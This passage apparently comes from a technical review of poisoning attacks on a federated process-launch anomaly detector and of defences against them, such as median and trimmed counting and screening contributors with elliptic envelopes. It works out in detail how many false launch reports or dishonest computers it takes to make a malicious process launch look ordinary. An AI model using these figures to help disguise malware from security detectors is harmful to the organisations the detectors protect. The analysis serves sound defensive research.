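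Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that such volumes could be innocent, since compiling a program on a software developer's machine can launch thousands of short-lived processes. This computer is only 0.4% of the pool's contributors.

The large computer also inflates the average used to describe the others. Without it, the mean would be 68,571 launches per computer instead of 91,007, and the median may well be lower still. Kirichenko and colleagues judge whether a false report would attract attention by comparing it with the roughly 90,000 launches of an average computer. The same report would stand out somewhat more against the other 246 computers.

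### Raising one pair's count, or moving every threshold

A contributor can make a pair look ordinary by reporting it often. Suppose one computer in the invented pool runs a script that makes Word open the command prompt 500 times a day. The pair count rises from 2 to 502, and the score rises from 0.01 to 2.3. On every computer that uses the pooled model, Word opening the command prompt now looks more common than expected by chance, although the script produced only 0.05% of all launches.

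The extra launches also add to the parent's and child's totals in the denominator, so each further launch raises the score by less. Pairs of very common programs are harder to disguise because their high totals mean they would often occur together by chance, so a contributor has to report many more launches before such a pair looks ordinary. Summing the counts doesn't limit how many launches a contributor can report, and Patel (2021) points out in *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* that a contributor can submit much higher counts than anyone else.

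A contributor that reports many launches can also move the thresholds, which changes the category of pairs it never reported. The threshold for category 1 depends on the lowest-scoring 10% of launches. If a contributor adds enough launches with very low scores, they fill that 10% and the threshold drops. A suspicious pair can then be above the threshold even though its own score hasn't changed. Other rare pairs with similar scores also move into less suspicious categories, so the detector becomes less sensitive to attacks unrelated to the false report.

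Kirichenko and colleagues estimate that it would take about 2.2 million launches, or 10% of the pool, to pull the threshold for category 1 down to a very low value, and about 220,000, or 1%, to do the same for category 10. The large computer has 5.6 million launches, enough to fill the lowest tenth of the ranking two and a half times over if they all had low scores. Another computer, with 68,571 launches, could fill only the lowest 0.3%. But the thresholds that matter most for alarms are much further down the ranking. Only about 225 launches lie below the threshold between categories 40 and 50, and almost any computer could supply that many.

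High-scoring launches push the thresholds up instead. Suppose the large computer is honest but compiles software all day, using programs that no other computer runs, and all its launches score above the lowest tenth. The lowest tenth of the pool, 2.25 million launches, would then come entirely from the other 246 computers and make up 13.3% of their launches instead of 10%. This would increase false alarms on those computers, because about 560,000 more of their launches a day would fall outside category 1, and each of the more suspicious categories would also take in a third more of their launches.

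### What one dishonest contributor achieved in simulation

Kirichenko and colleagues simulated an attacker who controls one of the 247 computers and submits one false report. The attacker knows the current pooled model but not what the other computers will report in the next round. The attacker wants to make a chosen process launch look ordinary before using it in an attack.

Raising the chosen pair's own count worked in about half of the cases when the attacker used the exact count calculated from the old model, and in all of them when the attacker added 20% to allow for changes in the other reports. If either program in the pair had a total in the tens of thousands, a few hundred or a few thousand false launches were enough. The most common programs required far more. One simulated attack needed 145,920 false launches, which is more than the average computer reports in a day.

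Using negative counts to lower the parent's and the child's totals was less practical. It succeeded in 70% to 80% of cases, but it sometimes overshot and produced a negative score, which put the pair in the most suspicious category. An operator can prevent this attack by rejecting negative counts, since a true launch count is never below zero.

The researchers then tried to move the thresholds with false reports of unrelated rare launches. In one test, 9,047 false launches, or 0.04% of the pool, moved the chosen pair from category 50 to category 30. In the other, 345,466 false launches, or 1.5% of the pool, moved a different pair from category 40 to category 10. Both percentages fall within the bands that define the new categories.

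Disguising a launch by moving the thresholds takes many more false launches than reporting the launch itself. Kirichenko and colleagues tested both methods on the same pair. Moving the thresholds with 9,047 unrelated launches put the pair in category 30, while false reports of the pair itself used 410 launches to aim for category 20 and 3,244 to aim for category 1. Reaching category 1 by moving the thresholds would have taken about 700 times as many launches as the 3,244. The advantage of moving the thresholds is that the false report never mentions the pair the attacker plans to use, so an operator who searches the report for that pair will find nothing.

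Larger false reports were easier to notice. The 9,047 false launches were about a tenth of an average computer's report, and the pooled score distribution looked almost the same after they were added. The very lowest scores differed visibly, but ordinary day-to-day changes in what people run could have caused that. The 345,466 false launches increased the density of the lowest scores thirtyfold and left several thresholds clustered just below the chosen pair. An operator who tracked the thresholds from one round to the next would notice the cluster.

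The bigger of these two attacks would have been easier to hide in the large computer's report. An extra 345,466 launches would make an average computer's report nearly five times as large but add only 6% to the large computer's 5.6 million. A check on each contributor's volume could easily miss that increase, although the thresholds would still visibly move.

Comparing each report with the others helps little because honest computers differ so much. Kirichenko and colleagues plot the score distributions of four of them and describe all four as completely different. They had more success comparing a computer with its own past. They added the false launches to the data of one computer, which had last reported 93,423 launches of 556 pairs. The larger attacks stood out clearly against the earlier report, but an attack of a few hundred launches was still hard to see. The method also needs an honest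 earlier report, which an attacker who has controlled the computer from the start will never have supplied.

### Whether unequal volumes harm the detector

Kirichenko and colleagues write that differences in volume "do not affect the efficacy of the model". Later in the article, they advise operators to normalise contributions so that every computer has equal weight, because summing raw counts gives a dishonest contributor too much influence. A version of the article on F-Secure's blog omits the remark but keeps the advice.

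The two statements are compatible if the remark refers only to honest computers. Marchal and colleagues offer some support for that reading when they write that the plain sum had been tested extensively and produced sensible categories for finding malicious launches. Those sums presumably included some very large contributors. The detector can clearly be useful despite unequal volumes, but the volumes may still affect it.

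According to the formula, the stronger claim would hold if every computer launched the same pairs in the same proportions. One computer could then report a hundred times as much as the others without changing any share, and the scores would change only by the tiny effect of the smoothing constants. But the computers in the study launched very different programs, so a large contributor changes the shares as well as the total.

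In the invented pool, one computer can distort the scores without any attack. If a computer that compiles software joins the pool and its build tool starts the command prompt 250,000 times a day, it supplies a fifth of the enlarged pool, a smaller share than the large computer had in the real data. The command prompt's total rises from 20,000 to 270,000, and the score for the Windows desktop starting it falls from 6 to 0.56. Users still started the command prompt from the desktop 12,000 times, but the detector now treats this as rarer than chance would predict. Whether it raises an alarm depends on where the thresholds end up.

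Normalisation would prevent most of this distortion. If each computer submits frequencies that add up to 1, the large computer's share of the real pool drops from 25% to 0.4%. No single contributor could then fill the lowest 10% or 1% of the ranking. But 0.4% is still more than enough to fill the lowest 0.1%, which contains all the most suspicious categories. An equal share of this pool also amounts to 91,007 launches, while the smallest simulated attacks needed only a few hundred.

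Equal weights also give small contributors more influence. If a computer recorded only 1,000 launches, its share of the pool would rise from 0.004% to 0.4%, so each launch it reported would count 91 times as much as before. An attacker using a quiet computer could therefore make a rare pair look common with far fewer false launches. Marchal and colleagues later tested normalisation alongside other defences and concluded that it can make poisoning easier if contributors' data differ, because it shrinks the large honest contributions that would otherwise dilute the false ones.

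## Median and trimmed process-launch counts under attack

To defend PLD, Marchal and colleagues tried replacing the sum of launch counts with a median, trimmed counts or equal weights, and attacked each version. They pooled reports from 3,149 computers from 16 September 2020. The simulated attacker knew the previous day's pooled model, built with the same rule, and used it to calculate how many false launches to send.

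The trimmed estimators discard the largest 10%, 30% or 50% of the counts from computers that reported a given pair of programs. They keep the small counts, because most computers report zero for most pairs and those zeros are already excluded. The equal-weight estimator scales each computer's counts to add up to 1, then also trims the largest 10%.

The attacker targeted five rare launches, which the plain sum put in category 6 or 7 without an attack. Between one and five honest computers reported each launch. The attacker tried to move each launch into category 1, the least suspicious, by having one computer report it many times. The table gives the resulting categories.

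| Target launch | Honest reporters | Honest launches | Sum, no attack | Sum | Median | 10% trimmed | 30% trimmed | 50% trimmed | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cmd.exe starts cabarc.exe | 3 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| services.exe starts check_mk_agent.exe | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| KAPS.exe starts conhost.exe | 4 | 18 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
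| Teams.exe starts OUTLOOK.EXE | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| ngentask.exe starts WerFault.exe | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Trimming 10% gave the same categories as the plain sum, and equal weights did better on only one target. The median and 50% trimming kept all five targets in category 4 or 5. Trimming 30% protected the three targets with at least three honest reporters and failed on the other two.

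Even the successful rules did not restore the original categories. In the earlier pool of 247 computers, security staff could realistically have read only the launches in what is here category 6 or higher. By that standard, they would not read a target in category 5. The false launches did not cause all of the drop. With 50% trimming, the pooled count for ngentask.exe starting WerFault.exe was 2, the honest total, but the launch still landed in category 4 because trimming also changes the counts of all the other pairs.

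### A median over reporters

Marchal and colleagues' printed formula takes the median over all N contributors. With 3,149 computers and at most five honest reporters, that median would be zero for every target, with or without an attacker, but they report pooled counts of 32, 6, 25, 6 and 4. They also write, and Patel repeats, that an event reported by a single computer leaves only one value to take a median of. This explanation makes sense only if the other 3,148 computers are left out rather than counted as zeros.

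The published numbers fit a different rule, which takes the median over the reporters only and multiplies it by the number of reporters. With an even number of reporters, it uses the lower of the two middle values. This rule is a reconstruction from the results, and Marchal and colleagues do not describe it in these terms. The next table applies it to the attack from one computer, whose huge false count is always the largest.

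| Target launch | Honest counts | Reporters, with the attacker | Median | Median × reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cmd.exe starts cabarc.exe | 1, 8, 15 (inferred) | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| services.exe starts check_mk_agent.exe | 1, 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| KAPS.exe starts conhost.exe | two that add up to 5, then 5 and 8 (inferred) | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Teams.exe starts OUTLOOK.EXE | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| ngentask.exe starts WerFault.exe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

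The last column matches the published pooled counts in all five rows. In three rows, the honest counts follow from the totals alone, since two computers with three launches between them must have reported 1 and 2. The other two rows require inference. For cmd.exe starting cabarc.exe, a pooled count of 32 from four reporters gives a median of 8. Trimming 50% leaves the two smallest counts, which add up to 9, so they are 1 and 8. The honest total is 24, so the largest honest count is 15.

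With one attacker, all but one of the trimmed results fit a similar rule, which rounds the number of discarded counts down to a whole number and adds up the rest. Ten per cent of four reporters is 0.4, which rounds down to zero, so a 10% trim discards nothing until an event has at least ten reporters. A 30% trim needs four reporters and a 50% trim needs two. The 30% trim failed on two targets because they had only two or three reporters, including the attacker. The exception to the rule is the 50% trim for Teams.exe starting OUTLOOK.EXE, where discarding three of the six counts would leave a pooled count of 3, but the published count is 5. The software may have removed only the counts above a cut-off, which would keep all five honest counts of 1.

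Using the lower middle value as the median determined one of the results. For ngentask.exe starting WerFault.exe, one honest reporter gave a count of 2 and one dishonest reporter gave a huge count. The usual median of two values is their midpoint, and multiplying that by two gives their sum, so the false count would have been included in full.

### How many dishonest computers it takes

Marchal and colleagues then split the same attack among five computers. The median and 50% trimming still protected the launch of OUTLOOK.EXE by Teams.exe, the only target with five honest reporters, keeping it in categories 5 and 4 respectively. Every other combination of rule and target failed, leaving the target in category 1 or 2. With ten dishonest computers, they retested only the median and 50% trimming, and both failed on all five targets.

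In the reconstruction, the median fails as soon as dishonest reporters outnumber honest ones. Two dishonest computers are enough for the target with one honest reporter, and six are enough for the target with five. Five dishonest computers are 0.16% of the pool, but they are a majority of the reporters for four of the five targets. The median still has a breakdown point of one half, but that means half of the few computers that report a rare event, so the thousands that never saw it offer no protection.

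Marchal and colleagues assume that an attacker might control a few dozen computers, either by breaking into them or by buying licences for new ones. Such an attacker doesn't need to know exactly how many honest reporters a target has. Each honest reporter must have reported at least one launch, so a pooled count of 5 means there are at most five of them, and six dishonest computers would outnumber them.

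The published counts from the larger attacks also fit the reconstruction. With five dishonest computers, the median's pooled count for cmd.exe starting cabarc.exe was 153,584. Eight computers reported the launch, and 153,584 is 8 × 19,198. In order of size, the reports would be 1, 8, 15 and then 19,198 five times, so the lower middle value is the false 19,198. Every other median count in the tests with five and ten dishonest computers is also a multiple of the number of computers that reported the launch.

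Once the attackers have a majority, this rule helps them. The five computers each sent 19,198 false launches, 95,990 in all, but the rule also counted 19,198 for each of the three honest computers. Against the plain sum, five computers had to send about 2.8 million false launches of the same pair to reach category 1. For the four targets that the median failed to protect, the attackers needed 2 to 29 times fewer false launches against the median than against the sum.

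The multiplication explains only part of that saving. The rest probably comes from the score, which is a pair's count times the total number of launches, divided by the product of the parent's and child's totals. Suppose a robust rule shrinks the counts of all common pairs to a fraction f of their sums, because a few large computers supplied most of those launches. All three totals then shrink to the same fraction. The attacker's pair is too rare for the rule to change its count, so its score is multiplied by 1/f. If f is one half, the attacker needs half as many false launches to reach the same score.

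The results for 10% trimming support the same conclusion. Trimming removed none of the false counts for the five targets, yet a single attacker needed only 8% to 74% as many false launches as it did against the plain sum. A smaller false count is also easier to hide, as Marchal and colleagues point out. Trimming that is too light to protect rare events can therefore be worse than no trimming.

In the test with five dishonest computers, the pooled counts under 30% and 50% trimming are identical for four of the five targets. For cmd.exe starting cabarc.exe, both are 35,134, which is the honest total of 24 plus 5 × 7,022, so all five false counts evidently survived both trims. A cut-off that spares tied counts would explain this too, because five equal false counts that form the majority would sit exactly on it. But the attacker calculated 7,022 from the previous day's model, which should have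 differed between the two trims, so it remains unexplained why the false count was the same under both.

### Counting the zeros

A median over all 3,149 computers would have resisted these attacks. The median is the 1,575th count in order of size, so the attacker would need about 1,570 computers to raise a target's median count above zero, and ten or fifty would have no effect.

The same calculation applies to honest reports. An event has a median of zero unless at least 1,575 computers report it, and Marchal and colleagues found that most pairs of programs occurred on fewer than ten. With nearly every median at zero, the detector could not distinguish a launch that 1,500 computers perform every day from one never seen before. If the programs are common, both launches would get the lowest possible score. Security staff would have to read alarms about both or set a threshold so strict that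 they missed the attack too.

Including the zeros in a median protects the counts but removes the information about rare events. If the operator leaves the zeros out to keep that information, a few dishonest reporters can control it.

Poisoning attacks have this advantage against detectors that look for rare kinds of event, where most contributors have nothing to report. Marchal and colleagues argue that every poisoning attack on an anomaly detector has it, because the detector's targets are rare by definition, but that is too broad. In the failed-login example, all ten computers reported a number and the attack was an unusually high value, so the median was taken over ten values.

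### The same problem in recommender systems

Marchal and colleagues expected recommender systems to have the same weakness, and a later experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) supports this. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* studied systems that suggest films or games. Each user's device keeps the user's history private and sends the operator only proposed changes to the model's description of each item. A device has useful changes only for items its user has watched or played, so most users contribute nothing to most items.

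Zhang and colleagues saw that a median over all users would be pulled towards zero, so they took it separately for each item, over the users who had dealt with that item. They then derived how many dishonest users it takes to control an item. Let h be the number of honest users who contribute to the item, a the number of dishonest ones, and α the breakdown point of the rule. The attackers win if

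a / (h + a) > α, which is the same as h < a × (1 − α)/α

For a median, α is one half and the condition becomes h < a, the majority condition that determined the process-launch results. With α = 0.3, the formula also correctly predicts which targets a single attacker could disguise under 30% trimming.

In a data set of 3,753 users and 5,134 games from the games platform Steam, 97% of the games had fewer than 200 users. An attacker with 197 accounts would make up 5% of all users and outnumber the honest users of nearly all those games. Registering new accounts is also much easier than breaking into office computers.

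Zhang and colleagues tested this on the Steam data and two film-rating datasets, MovieLens 100K and MovieLens 1M. They hid one item from each honest user's history, mixed it with 100 items the user had never chosen, and measured how often the system ranked the hidden item in its top five. Random guessing would succeed about 5% of the time. Their strongest attacker saw all the honest changes and sent opposite ones for every item.

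| Data set | No attack | Mean, 1% dishonest | Median, 1% | Trimmed mean, 1% | Mean, 5% dishonest | Median, 5% | Trimmed mean, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 25.1% | 5.5% | 23.1% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| MovieLens 1M | 31.2% | 11.5% | 29.6% | 25.9% | 7.3% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Steam | 57.3% | 6.8% | 17.2% | 20.0% | 6.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

When 1% of the users were dishonest, the median and the trimmed mean helped a great deal, particularly on the film data. At 5%, they did worse than the plain mean on all three data sets and worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues explain that when most of the changes being combined are false, the median is a false change, while the mean still includes the honest ones.

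They also limited each dishonest account to as many items as the most active honest user had, which makes the accounts harder to spot. At 5%, the median then scored 12.0% on MovieLens 100K, compared with 5.4% for the mean, but remained worse than the mean on the other two data sets. These attackers wanted to ruin the whole recommender. An attacker targeting a single rare item needs far fewer accounts, because they only have to outnumber that item's honest users.

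### Limiting what one reporter can change

The extreme case is an event that no honest contributor reports. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) discuss this case for online platforms where voters score a huge number of items. If no honest voter has scored an item, one dishonest voter can give it any score, even if the platform uses the median. They therefore look for a rule under which one voter can never move a result by more than a fixed amount L, however few others have voted. Neither the mean nor the median has this property.

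Their solution is a median with a pull towards zero. An ordinary median is the value z with the smallest total distance from all the reports. Allouah and colleagues add a penalty for large values and choose the z that minimises

z²/(2L) + |z − x₁| + |z − x₂| + … + |z − xₙ|

where x₁ to xₙ are the reports. Where z falls between two reports, the minimum is at the point where z/L equals the number of reports above z minus the number below it. A single report of any size can therefore raise z from zero to L at most, and F dishonest voters can shift the result by no more than F × L.

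For example, the launch of cabarc.exe has honest counts of 1, 8 and 15 and five false counts of 19,198. If L is 10, z is 20, because five reports lie above 20 and three below. Multiplying z by the number of reporters, eight, gives a pooled count of 160 instead of 153,584. The attack still has some effect, because 160 is well above the honest total of 24.

The rule hardly changes the counts for common events. If 3,000 computers report an event and their median is 1,000 launches, a z near 1,000 needs only about 100 more reports above it than below, which puts it at roughly the 48th percentile. The rule distorts counts more for events that are frequent on just a few computers. If three honest computers each report 50 launches, z is 30, so a harmless program looks rarer than it is and may cause false alarms. A larger L reduces this distortion but gives each dishonest reporter more influence.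 Allouah and colleagues designed the rule for votes, and its effect on PLD's categories would also depend on how it changed the totals for parents and children.

### False reports of many unrelated events

None of the rules Marchal and colleagues tested fully stopped the other attack on PLD, in which one computer lowers the category thresholds by reporting many rare launches unrelated to the target. With the plain sum, this attack moved four of the five targets to category 4 and the fifth to category 5.

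With the median, all five ended in category 4. The false launches were mostly pairs that no other computer had reported. The median of one report is the report itself, and 50% trimming removes nothing from a single report because half of one rounds down to zero, so both methods left these launches unchanged. If the rule also shrinks the honest counts of common pairs, the false launches become a larger share of the pool and fill more of the lowest band.

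Trimming was less consistent. Across the three trimming levels and five targets, seven of the fifteen results were category 5 and eight were category 4. Trimming can remove a false count only if enough honest computers report the same pair, and the number that do varies from one false launch to the next. Raising the trimming level from 10% to 50% brought no clear improvement. Three targets were in category 5 at 10% trimming, and two were in category 5 at each of the higher levels.

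More honest contributors to the target would not help here either, because the attacker never reports the target and so there is no false count for them to outvote. Marchal and colleagues ran this attack from only one computer, but they expected their results for several computers to apply to it too. Using more computers would at least let the attacker send fewer false launches from each.

### Why equal weights can help an attacker

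Equal weights limit each computer's total influence, and therefore how far it can shift the thresholds. In a pool of 3,149 computers, each supplies about 0.03% of the weight before trimming. A computer that reported only low-scoring launches could fill the lowest 0.01% of the ranking, which lifts a target into category 4, but it would take about four such computers to fill the lowest 0.1% and reach category 3. In the tests, the targets ended in the same categories as with the plain sum, four in category 4 and one in category 5, because the limit was too high to affect an attack of this size.

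The cap is also too high to protect a rare target from false reports of the target itself. Suppose the parent and the child each account for 0.1% of all launches in the pool. By the scoring formula without its constants, the pair looks as common as chance would predict if it makes up 0.1% × 0.1%, or one millionth, of the pool. That is about 0.3% of one computer's weight. A computer that honestly reports 70,000 launches would need to add about 220 false launches of the pair to reach that share, and one with 1,000 launches would need to add three or four. Marchal and colleagues similarly explain that equal weights fail because the false launches add so little to the computer's total that scaling barely reduces them.

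The cap can work for pairs of very common programs. If the parent and the child each account for 5% of all launches, the pair would have to make up 0.25% of the pool to look ordinary, which is the full weight of about eight computers. An attacker with one computer could not reach that share, however many false launches it reported.

Equal weights can also make an attack easier by shrinking large honest reports. If a few busy servers supply most of a parent's launches, the plain sum gives that parent a high total, and the attacker needs many false launches to make one of its rare pairs look common. Equal weights reduce the servers' share, which lowers the parent's total, so the attacker needs fewer false launches.

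Marchal and colleagues write that equal weights reduced the number of false launches needed to reach category 1, but their results are mixed. With one attacker, the pooled count was lower than the plain-sum count for three of the five targets. It fell from 2,684,834 to 39,699 for cmd.exe starting cabarc.exe, but rose slightly for Teams.exe starting OUTLOOK.EXE and from 15,216 to 43,192 for services.exe starting check_mk_agent.exe. With five attackers, it was lower for four of the five. The size of these differences is uncertain because it is unclear how Marchal and colleagues converted frequencies back into counts. Whether equal weights help the attacker depends on which computers supply the honest launches of the two programs, so an operator would have to check each pair.

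## What robust counting did to anomaly scores, and the alternative of rejecting contributors

Marchal and colleagues also pooled the same 3,149 reports under each counting rule with no attacker present, and measured how far pairs of programs moved from their categories under the plain sum. The average change was 0.75 categories with equal weights, 0.92 with the median, 0.96 with 30% trimming and 1.13 with 50% trimming. Some pairs moved up to five categories under the median and 50% trimming, which had best resisted a single attacker, compared with at most four under equal weights, which had given almost no protection.

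These averages are of little use for judging the launches that security staff would read. They include a pair only if at least one of the two models being compared put it in category 1 or 2, the least suspicious. A launch in category 6 under the sum is therefore left out if it stays there under the other rule, and is included only if it drops by at least four categories.

The averages also do not show the direction of the moves. A move from category 6 to category 1 could hide an attack, while a move from 1 to 6 would cause false alarms. Marchal and colleagues warn about moves to category 1, which would produce the result an attacker wants even if no one had poisoned the data, but they do not report how many pairs moved each way.

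### How a rare launch loses its rank

The shrinking of common counts that made attacks cheaper also affects honest data. If a rule divides every common count by k, the total T, the parent's launches P and the child's launches C all shrink k-fold, while a rare pair's count N stays the same. Without the smoothing constants, the pair's new score is

N × (T/k) / ((P/k) × (C/k)) = k × N × T / (P × C)

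The score rises k-fold, so the pair looks less anomalous. The table applies k = 10 to the invented pool of a million launches.

| Launch | Pair count | Parent's launches | Child's launches | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word starts the command prompt | 2, unchanged | 10,000 → 1,000 | 20,000 → 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| The Windows desktop starts the command prompt | 12,000 → 1,200 | 100,000 → 10,000 | 20,000 → 2,000 | 6 | 6 |
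| An updater starts its own helper program | 3, unchanged | 3, unchanged | 3, unchanged | 333,333 | 33,333 |

Only the suspicious launch's score moves closer to normal. The common pair's score stays the same, and the updater's score falls but remains enormous. A robust counting rule can also make a harmless pair look more suspicious. If one busy server supplies nearly all of a pair's launches, trimming might cut the pair's count a hundredfold while the three totals each fall only tenfold, and the pair's score would then drop tenfold.

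Category thresholds depend on rank, so a higher score alone doesn't change a pair's category. If the scores of all low-scoring pairs rise tenfold, their order stays the same, but their launches now make up ten times as large a share of the smaller pool. A pair that ranked at the lowest 0.0005% of launches, in category 6, now ranks at the lowest 0.005%, in category 5. In this simplified case, each tenfold reduction in the common counts makes a rare pair one category less suspicious.

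The attack tests show such a shift in real data. In eight tests, 30% or 50% trimming kept the target's pooled count at or below the honest total. In all eight, the target still looked less suspicious than it did when counts were summed without an attack, by one category in four tests and by two in the other four.

Marchal and colleagues also list the five targets' categories without an attack. In that list, no target moves by more than one category under the median, equal weights or a trimmed mean. They do not give the trimming level used there, but the drops of two categories suggest that it was lighter than 30%.

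### Whether robust counting is worth using

Patel concludes that robust aggregation would significantly degrade the model and is "not worth using in practice". Marchal and colleagues go further and rule it out for federated learning on non-i.i.d. data in general. Their comparison without an attacker only weakly supports either claim, because it measures disagreement with the plain sum rather than missed attacks.

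They use the sum as the reference because they had tuned it and found it effective at detecting malicious launches. They did not tune the other rules in the same way. A change of category may even be an improvement. Teams starting Outlook once on each of five computers is probably harmless, so moving that launch from category 6 to category 5 could prevent a false alarm, but the comparison counts every change from the sum's category as damage.

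Some of the change may also be only in the labels. In the simplified case with k = 10, the launches that used to fall in category 6 and above now fall in category 5 and above, in the same order. An operator who starts reading alarms at category 5 instead of category 6 therefore gets the same list as before, with the same workload and sensitivity.

Relabelling would not repair everything, because the shift differs between pairs. The number of launches a pair needs to reach category 1 is proportional to P × C / T. With 10% trimming, that number fell to 8% of its former value for one target and to 74% for another. Since T and the threshold are the same for both, their parents' and children's totals must have shrunk by different amounts. The score of one rare launch therefore rose by a factor about nine times as large as the other's. Changes like these can alter whether a harmless launch ranks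 above or below a dangerous one.

A fair test would run each model on launches from known attacks, set the thresholds so that every model raises the same number of alarms a day, and compare sensitivity. Marchal and colleagues did not do this, so we don't know how many more attacks robust counting misses. Ten dishonest computers defeated the median and 50% trimming on every target, which is a better reason to reject these rules for PLD than lost sensitivity.

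### Judging each contribution as a whole

Marchal and colleagues instead screen contributors. They keep the plain sum but first reject contributions with an unusually large share of low-scoring launches. Both attacks they studied produce this pattern. In one, the attacker reports a single rare pair many times, and in the other, the attacker reports many rare pairs a few times each.

They describe each contribution by 18 numbers, two for each of categories 2 to 10. One is the share of the contribution's launches that fall in the category, and the other is the share that belong to the category's most frequent pair. If a computer reports 100,000 launches, with 50 in category 5 and 30 of those from its most frequent pair, its two numbers for that category are 0.0005 and 0.0003. They leave out category 1 because it contains only common, harmless launches.

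Marchal and colleagues tested whether these numbers separate honest from poisoned contributions by poisoning a copy of each of 500 honest ones. Adding 1,630 launches of one pair from category 6 raised the share of the most frequent pair in that category from about 0.00001 to between 0.01 and 0.1. Adding 60,862 unrelated rare launches had a similarly large effect on the total shares for categories 6 to 8.

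Screening contributors avoids the problem that made the median fail, which was too few reporters. Every computer has a share of rare launches, even if that share is zero, so the screen can compare each contribution with thousands of others. Five dishonest computers are then a small minority of the 3,149 being compared.

To decide which contributions are unusual, the screen uses an *elliptic envelope*, a boundary around the bulk of the honest data. With one feature, the boundary would be a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it is an ellipse that also takes account of how the features vary together. The distance of a contribution x from the centre μ is

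d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features moves together. The operator rejects a contribution if its distance exceeds a cut-off.

### A trimmed estimate inside the screen

The envelope itself probably uses a form of trimming. Marchal and colleagues do not name their software, but they describe a setting called contamination as the share of training data to discard while fitting the ellipse. The widely used Python library scikit-learn also has a contamination setting in its version of the method, but according to *sklearn.covariance.EllipticEnvelope*, it determines only the cut-off. A separate setting determines how much of the data shapes the ellipse, and by default the initial fit uses just over half of the observations. Under either description, the fit leaves out some outliers.

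scikit-learn fits the ellipse with the *minimum covariance determinant* (MCD), a method that Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, review in detail. The MCD searches for the h observations, out of n, that form the most compact cloud, meaning the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. It takes the centre and, after a correction for scale, the covariance from those h observations alone.

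With one feature, the MCD reduces to the mean and standard deviation of the h values with the smallest variance. For the ten failed-login counts and h = 6, those values are 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7, with a mean of 5.5, so the 400 has no influence. Hubert and colleagues apply the MCD to 59 Italian wines described by 13 chemical measurements. Distances based on the ordinary mean and covariance flag no wines, while distances based on the MCD show seven clear outliers.

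Using only half of the data makes estimates less precise, which matters in small samples. With ten features, the MCD's estimates of variance have an efficiency of 20.5% on normally distributed data. A second step, which brings back all observations within a cut-off and recalculates the ellipse, raises this to 82%. Marchal and colleagues trained their main version of the screen on 18,291 contributions, so the remaining loss would hardly matter.

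Zeros are a more serious problem. If more than half the observations have the same value for one feature, the MCD can choose a subset with no variation in that feature. The determinant is then zero, and Σ has no ordinary inverse. The MAD failed for the same reason when most computers reported no failed logins.

PLD's most suspicious categories make this situation almost certain. If the 3,149 computers averaged as many launches as the earlier 247, they made about 287 million a day, and only about 29 of those launches fell in categories 8 to 10. At least 99% of the contributions would then have zeros for all six of those features. scikit-learn uses a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists even for such a matrix, but Marchal and colleagues do not explain how their software dealt with the zeros.

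The screen uses its robust estimate only as a baseline for judging each contribution's raw shares. The raw counts of accepted contributions go into the sum, so a rare launch on an accepted computer keeps its full count, and the counts of common pairs do not shrink.

### Detection rates and the rival method

Marchal and colleagues compared their screen with AUROR, a method for neural networks. Shen, Tople and Saxena designed it in *AUROR* (2016) for systems in which each user submits changes to a shared model. For each feature, AUROR splits the users into two clusters. If the clusters' centres are far enough apart, it treats the smaller cluster as suspect, because it assumes that most users are honest. It rejects users who fall in the suspect cluster for more than half of the features with clusters that far apart.

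Shen and colleagues tested AUROR on images of handwritten digits and traffic signs with 30 users who each held the same amount of data. When 10% to 30% of the users were malicious, AUROR found all of them. PLD's contributors are far less alike. Marchal and colleagues also changed the method, counting all 18 features without checking the distance between clusters and rejecting a contributor after four suspect results. The version of AUROR in their comparison therefore lacks a check that might have prevented it from rejecting some honest computers.

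The table gives the range of results over the five target launches. Precision is the share of rejected contributions that were really poisoned.

| Attack | Envelope setting | Envelope: poisoned found | Envelope: precision | AUROR: poisoned found | AUROR: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many false launches of the target, 1,000 poisoned contributions | 0.05 | 100% | 85–87% | 87–100% | 68–72% |
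| Unrelated rare launches, 1,000 poisoned contributions | 0.001 | 100% | 99.7–99.9% | 66–96% | 62–72% |
| False launches of the target split among 50 computers | 0.05 | 98–100% | not reported | 14–94% | not reported |

Splitting the attack divided each computer's false count by 50, yet the envelope missed only one of the 250 poisoned contributions across the five targets. Patel notes that this contribution supplied just 2% of the false launches its attack needed. A miss matters much more when a single computer supplies all the false launches, because the sum then includes the attack's entire false count.

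Precision would be much lower in normal use. In the first two tests, almost a third of the 3,149 contributions were poisoned. If only one were poisoned, a screen that wrongly rejected 6.1% of honest contributions would reject about 192 honest computers along with it, for a precision of about 0.5%. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would reject about three, for a precision of about 25%.

Marchal and colleagues measured false-positive rates of about 6.1% and 0.1% on 18,736 honest contributions, with the setting at 0.05 and 0.001 respectively. In a pool of 40,000 contributors, those rates would mean about 2,440 or 40 honest contributions rejected a day. The rates are close to the settings, as expected if the setting fixes the share of training data outside the ellipse.

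The lower setting clearly sacrifices less, but the main tests of false launches of the target used only the higher one. A smaller experiment by Marchal and colleagues gives some idea of the difference. They applied nine attacks to 500 honest contributions, making 4,500 poisoned ones. At 0.05, the envelope found all the poisoned contributions and wrongly rejected 14 honest ones. At 0.001, it missed 23 poisoned contributions and rejected one honest one. At an intermediate setting of 0.01, it found all 4,500 and rejected three honest ones. This looks like a better compromise than either setting used later, though 500 honest contributions are too few to be sure.

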